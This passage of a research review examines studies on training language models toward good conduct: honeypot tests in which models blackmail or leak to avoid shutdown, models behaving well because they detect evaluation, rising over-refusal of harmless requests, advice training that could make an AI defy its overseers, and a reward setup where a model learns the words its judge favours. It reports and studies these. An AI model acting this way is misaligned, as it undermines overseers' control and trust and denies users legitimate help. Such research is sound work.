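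The add-ons trained on the constitution almost eliminated leaks by the main test model, Qwen3.5-4B, in a simulation where it could leak embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid a shutdown. They also made the model harder to persuade to help with harmful requests, although the training data contained no such requests. The add-ons trained on the handbook made it easier to persuade, so training on polished text from Claude is not enough by itself to produce the same effect.

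With the strongest add-ons, which subtracted the effect of the handbook, models refused 10 to 18 percentage points more of the harmless requests in tests of excessive caution. Most add-ons also made models somewhat worse at coding and using tools. Effects in the other model families were generally smaller. The study can't show what the advice contributed, because stories made up almost nine-tenths of the text. It also isn't fully independent, since Lowet was in Anthropic's fellowship programme and Claude wrote the data. A direct replication would train another company's model on the advice alone, with and without the final rewrite.

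Anthropic's own view has become more cautious. In December 2026, seven months after the advice study, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic studies what happens inside its models, and the post sets out research plans. It doesn't re-examine the advice dataset, so his claims and the advice result can both be right. Still, the post suggests that the advice result should be treated as an encouraging exception until somebody repeats it.

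### Good conduct and good judgement

The original honeypots are now too well known to show much about new models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran a blackmail and an espionage scenario 48 times on four newer models, two of them versions of Claude, and found no harmful actions. It attributes this to the scenarios having been public for so long that companies' training now covers them. Such exposure could explain a newer model's perfect score, but not the fall from 22% to 1% in Claude Sonnet 4, which had finished its initial training before the scenarios came out. Anthropic again found concerning behaviour in a later follow-up with new simulated settings.

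A model can also behave well because it detects that it is being tested. In an experiment described in the newsletter, Anthropic's researchers suppressed a model's internal signals for recognising an evaluation. Blackmail then appeared in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. In another study, Nemotron 49B, an open model, was given documents about how safety tests are built, with no examples of good behaviour. Its rate of harmful actions on the agentic tests fell from 56.3% to 3.2%. It may have become more careful, or only better at recognising tests. Kutasov and colleagues do not report a check of this kind on the model trained on advice.

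Even an honest pass is weak evidence of good judgement, because nearly everybody agrees that blackmail is wrong. The tests measure whether a model avoids an obvious wrong under pressure. In one response after the advice training, the AI rejects blackmail and then considers raising legitimate concerns about the rushed timetable for shutting it down. It drops that idea too, because the company's leaders have approved the plan. Some people would call this proper restraint and others would say the AI should have objected politely, but the test gives full marks whether or not it objects.

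The advice itself raises the same difficulty. In a conversation that the researchers picked at random, the user is in charge of cybersecurity for a power grid. Staff must approve any automatic defence that could affect more than 10% of the network, a rule introduced after an accidental power cut to 47,000 customers. Attacks now move faster than the approvals, and the user asks what the limit should be. Claude declines to name a figure and instead suggests finding out what caused the power cut, allowing instant responses only where they are easy to reverse, and speeding up the approval process. These suggestions are sensible, but an engineer under attack might reasonably have wanted a number. The study doesn't measure whether the training improved the model's advice, and no experts or users rated the advice.

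Good advice to a person can also conflict with how a developer wants an AI to behave. The engineers' ethics board decided that the city engineer should have defied her superior and reported the city to the state, and a good adviser would have told her so. Yet Anthropic's best instructions for the honeypots were for the AI to argue its case and then leave the decision to humans. If advice carries over to the AI's own behaviour, as the experiment suggests, then training on sound advice to whistleblowers might make an AI more willing to defy the people in charge of it. The dataset probably contains few such cases, because Claude chose principles that discourage extreme action. A developer who wanted better coverage of whistleblowing would have to add them, then test whether the model still distinguished what an engineer should do from what it may do itself.

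## Dilemmas taken from novels and a test of whether the source matters

Claude wrote Anthropic's advice dilemmas to fit principles the company had already chosen. Novelists have other aims, so the conflicts they write may include considerations nobody would think to put in a training case. *Literary Narrative as Moral Probe* (2026) recommends testing AI models with published fiction for this reason. It argues that fictional dilemmas come with emotions and circumstances, and that many have no correct answer.

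In October 2026, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet of Google DeepMind trained one copy of a small model on dilemmas from four classic novels and a second copy on dilemmas that a model had made up (*Consistency Is Not Validity*, 2026). The training method was the same for both, so the comparison gives some evidence on whether the source of a case matters.

### How much of the story reaches the model

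In *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip in an American children's magazine, each story comes with a verdict because Gallant behaves well and Goofus behaves badly. *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,387 short texts from the strip and replaces the boys' names with pronouns, so that a model can't infer the verdict from the names. The original texts don't come with labels for the principle behind each verdict. When crowdworkers picked principles from a list of 27, their agreement was only moderate (0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

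Other collections draw less on their sources than their names suggest. Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, produced 9,056 questions from 824 works, mostly science fiction, but relied on a language model's memory of the works without giving it the texts. In the question based on *The Terminator*, the military computer Skynet plans a nuclear strike to preserve life on the planet, whereas in the film it wants to protect itself. Sermanet and colleagues argue that a misremembered plot still makes a usable hypothetical. They are right, but the result is closer to synthetic data than to literature. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) starts from film synopses and tells a language model to invent a value conflict if the synopsis has no clear one.

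De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues fed the text of four out-of-copyright novels, one chunk at a time, to Gemma-4 31B, an open Google model. It extracted 185 dilemmas: 88 from *Les Misérables*, 39 from *Pride and Prejudice*, 33 from *Moby-Dick* and 25 from *Crime and Punishment*. Compassion was the most common of the competing values, appearing in 41 dilemmas.

Each record has a summary of three to five sentences, a question, two competing values and usually a short quotation. It has no verdict or rationale, although novelists often make their sympathies clear. The short summary also loses most of what *Literary Narrative as Moral Probe* values in fiction. For example, it reduces Jean Valjean's story, which runs for over a thousand pages in *Les Misérables*, to a paragraph.

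### Three conditions for a dilemma

A model can avoid a badly built dilemma by proposing an easy compromise. To remove such cases, the researchers had Gemma translate each one into logic as well. It wrote down the facts $P$ and two duties, $D_1$ and $D_2$. A *solver*, a program that works out whether a set of statements can all be true together, then checked three conditions:

1. $P \land D_1$ can be true, so the person can fulfil the first duty.
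2. $P \land D_2$ can be true, so the person can fulfil the second duty.
3. $P \land D_1 \land D_2$ cannot be true, so the person can't fulfil both.

Valjean's theft of a loaf for his sister's starving family shows how this works. Let $c$ mean that a child is starving, $m$ that he has a legal way to get food, and $b$ that he steals bread. The encoding could be

$$P = c \land \lnot m, \qquad D_1 = c \rightarrow b, \qquad D_2 = \lnot b.$$

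The facts and the first duty are both satisfied if he steals, and the facts and the second duty are both satisfied if he doesn't. But the facts and the first duty together require $b$, which the second duty forbids, so all three conditions hold.

Gemma's instructions included almost the same example, with the added fact that the man has stolen the bread. This example fails condition 2, because he can no longer refrain from a theft he has already committed. Gemma's other encodings were usually better, and 156 of the 185 dilemmas passed.

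The solver doesn't check whether an encoding is fair to the story. The formula $c \rightarrow b$ turns a duty to feed the child into a duty to steal. If the encoding instead allowed the child to be fed either through theft or because a baker gives Valjean a loaf, the solver would find a way to fulfil both duties, and the dilemma would disappear. Gemma's instructions favoured the first kind of encoding by asking for mutually exclusive duties where possible and suggesting that they be written as $X$ and $\lnot X$. Any such pair passes if the facts leave $X$ open, so a pass is weak evidence that the novel contains a real dilemma.

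The solver also can't weigh the duties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, a genuine dilemma also requires that neither duty overrides the other. In an example from Plato, a man has borrowed a weapon from a friend who is now out of his mind. Most people see at once that preventing harm matters more than returning the weapon. The case of the nurse whose colleague gave a patient a double dose would pass the solver's test too, since she can't both alert a doctor and keep the secret, but the patient's safety clearly matters more. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest giving the duties weights, but choosing those weights would itself require ethical judgement.

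### Rewarding the better argument

The researchers assumed that a model which argues well is more likely to judge well. They paired each of the 156 dilemmas with five ethical theories (Kantian deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory), which made 780 prompts. Gemma-4 4B, a much smaller model, went through them twice:

1. The model wrote eight answers to the prompt, all arguing from the assigned theory.
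2. The same model compared every pair of answers in both orders, 56 comparisons in all. It considered 15 criteria, such as whether the premises support the conclusion, and then picked the better argument. If its choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.
3. A program converted the wins and ties into a strength $s_i$ for each answer and took off a little for length.
4. Training made an answer more likely if it scored above the average of the other seven.

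If $z_i$ is the number of standard deviations by which answer $i$ is longer than the group's average, the quantities in steps 3 and 4 are

$$r_i = s_i - 0.3\,z_i, \qquad A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{7}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

Nothing in this process says what Valjean should do. Two answers with opposite verdicts can both do well if they argue well.

The judge was fairly good at recognising arguments that people like. On 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments, the untrained model chose the same argument in both presentation orders about two-thirds of the time. When it did, its choice matched people's ratings in 78.5% of cases.

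### Steadier verdicts without better judgement

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then tested the model on material unlike the novels.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places (ambiguous MoralChoice dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Reply hedges instead of giving clear advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sides with the narrator in both versions of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
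| Reply accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model finds the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and the order of the options affected its verdicts less, but it did no better or slightly worse on the other three tests.

The test for siding with the narrator comes from *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which took posts from r/AmItheAsshole in which voters had cleared the author and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other person's side. A model that clears both narrators is agreeing with whoever is speaking. The 11 models tested did this in 48% of cases on average. The true rate may be lower. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a course project, found that 52% of the retold posts had lost important details, and that excluding the poor retellings lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points. That casts doubt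 on the 45%, but less on the finding that training barely changed it, because the model was tested on the same posts before and after training.

Accepting the user's framing means answering without questioning a doubtful assumption. For example, one person asks whether it is wrong to expect pay from a brother's business while caring for their sick mother. A good reply would question whether the business owes any pay, while one that accepts the framing would only sympathise. The model being tested scored its own replies on this measure. By the larger Gemma's scores, the rate of accepting the framing rose from 54.3% to 58.6%. Both sets of scores show an increase, but their levels differ so much that only the direction is meaningful.

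The fable result is the least relevant to ethics. *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) collects 709 fables, mostly Western, and offers five possible morals for each. In one, a crane pulls a bone from a wolf's throat and asks for the promised reward. The wolf replies that the crane got its head out of his mouth unharmed, which was reward enough. The correct answer is "Expect no reward for serving the wicked". Choosing it mainly tests whether a model understands the author's point, although De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues treat it as a test of moral judgement with clear answers. A reader can find the moral and disagree with it, and Marcuzzo and colleagues replaced morals that reflected outdated values.

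The training clearly changed the model's style. The words "must" and "should" became much more common, "because" and "although" became rarer, and the average answer grew from 780 to 1,078 words. This happened under all five theories, and answers to the Kantian prompts used less Kantian vocabulary than before. Of the stylistic features that changed consistently, the judge favoured "must" and "should" most. MoralReason had rewarded its model for using words from a list. Here there was no list, but the model still learned to use words its judge favoured.

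A model can be perfectly consistent and still have poor judgement. A model that always recommended obeying the law would give the same answer when the options were swapped, but that answer would always be that Valjean should leave the child hungry. *SaGE* (2024) had already found that accuracy and consistency were not directly related in older models.

In one experiment, the researchers put four example answers in the untrained model's prompt. Even randomly chosen examples cut the share of verdicts that changed with the order to 4.3%, lower than training achieved. But they also raised the share of posts in which the model accepted the user's framing from 5.2% to 81.4%. Examples chosen to discourage flattery reduced how often the model sided with the narrator to 26.8%, but acceptance of the user's framing still rose to 29.0%.

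De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts adopts the nearest premise, which is usually the user's. This would explain why the model became both more decisive and more pliable, but they haven't tested it. The gain in consistency was also narrow. When the trained model again judged pairs of human-written arguments, changing their order changed its choice in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

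Consistency still has some value. In a paper with Jakob Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues argue that a model should be morally consistent unless it has a recognisable reason not to be and makes that reason clear. The order of two options is never such a reason, so the fall from 14.3% to 6.6% was a real improvement, though it isn't evidence that the remaining verdicts are sound.

### Novels against invented dilemmas

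For the comparison, a model wrote dilemmas that were not based on novels. The solver accepted 101 of the first batch of 130. In another 20, the person could fulfil both duties. The remaining nine had faulty encodings, mostly because the premise ruled out one of the duties, as in the bread example. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues added a second batch and trained a fresh copy of Gemma-4 4B in the same way as before.

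This copy learned nearly the same style. It reproduced 69% of the significant stylistic changes, typically at about 92% of their strength. Its verdicts changed with the order about as rarely as those of the model trained on novels, and the difference of one percentage point could easily be chance. The new style and the steadier verdicts appeared with either set of cases, so they came mainly from the reward.

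The copy trained on invented dilemmas did side with the narrator more often than the main run, which used the novels, by 4.6 points. This gap may not reflect an advantage for literature, because a third run, also trained on the novels, sided with the narrator 3.7 points more often than the main run. The third run differed from the main run only in letting training also adjust the model's private reasoning. The researchers trained each version only once, so the main run may have come out low by chance.

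The researchers therefore attribute a difference to the novels only where the synthetic run differed from the main run and the third run did not differ in the same way. The only result that qualified was that the copy trained on invented dilemmas hedged 5.6 points more often. But that result depends on the model's scoring of its own replies. In the third run, a smaller difference in hedging disappeared when the larger Gemma did the scoring, and the researchers didn't repeat that check for the synthetic run.

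The experiment is weak evidence that literature in general makes no difference, because both sets consisted of short summaries in the same format. The novels' dilemmas also weren't clearly more varied than the invented ones, which scored higher on one measure of variety and slightly lower on another. A stronger test would give the model whole chapters and leave it to identify the moral problem.

The training method also limited what the model could learn from the novels, because it practised writing arguments and never learned to reproduce the stories. Content can matter more when a model learns to write the stories itself. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models on short stories in which helpful characters turn harmful after an insult, and the models then did the same in ordinary conversations. In *Alignment Pretraining*, general fiction about well-behaved AIs improved behaviour less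 than synthetic text about how AIs act when the stakes are high. The text's relevance to the tests seems to have mattered more there than whether it was a story.

To separate the effect of the cases from that of the reward, a developer would also need to keep the 156 dilemmas and change the reward, for instance by using philosophers' rubrics. Another useful run would replace the self-judging model with a fixed judge, because without that comparison De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues can't tell whether the new style comes from self-judgement or from rewarding arguments in general.

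These results come from one small model and four nineteenth-century Western novels. A larger model might learn more from the same cases and would probably judge more consistently. On the human-written arguments, the larger Gemma failed to settle on a winner in 10.7% of pairs, compared with 33.5% for the small one.
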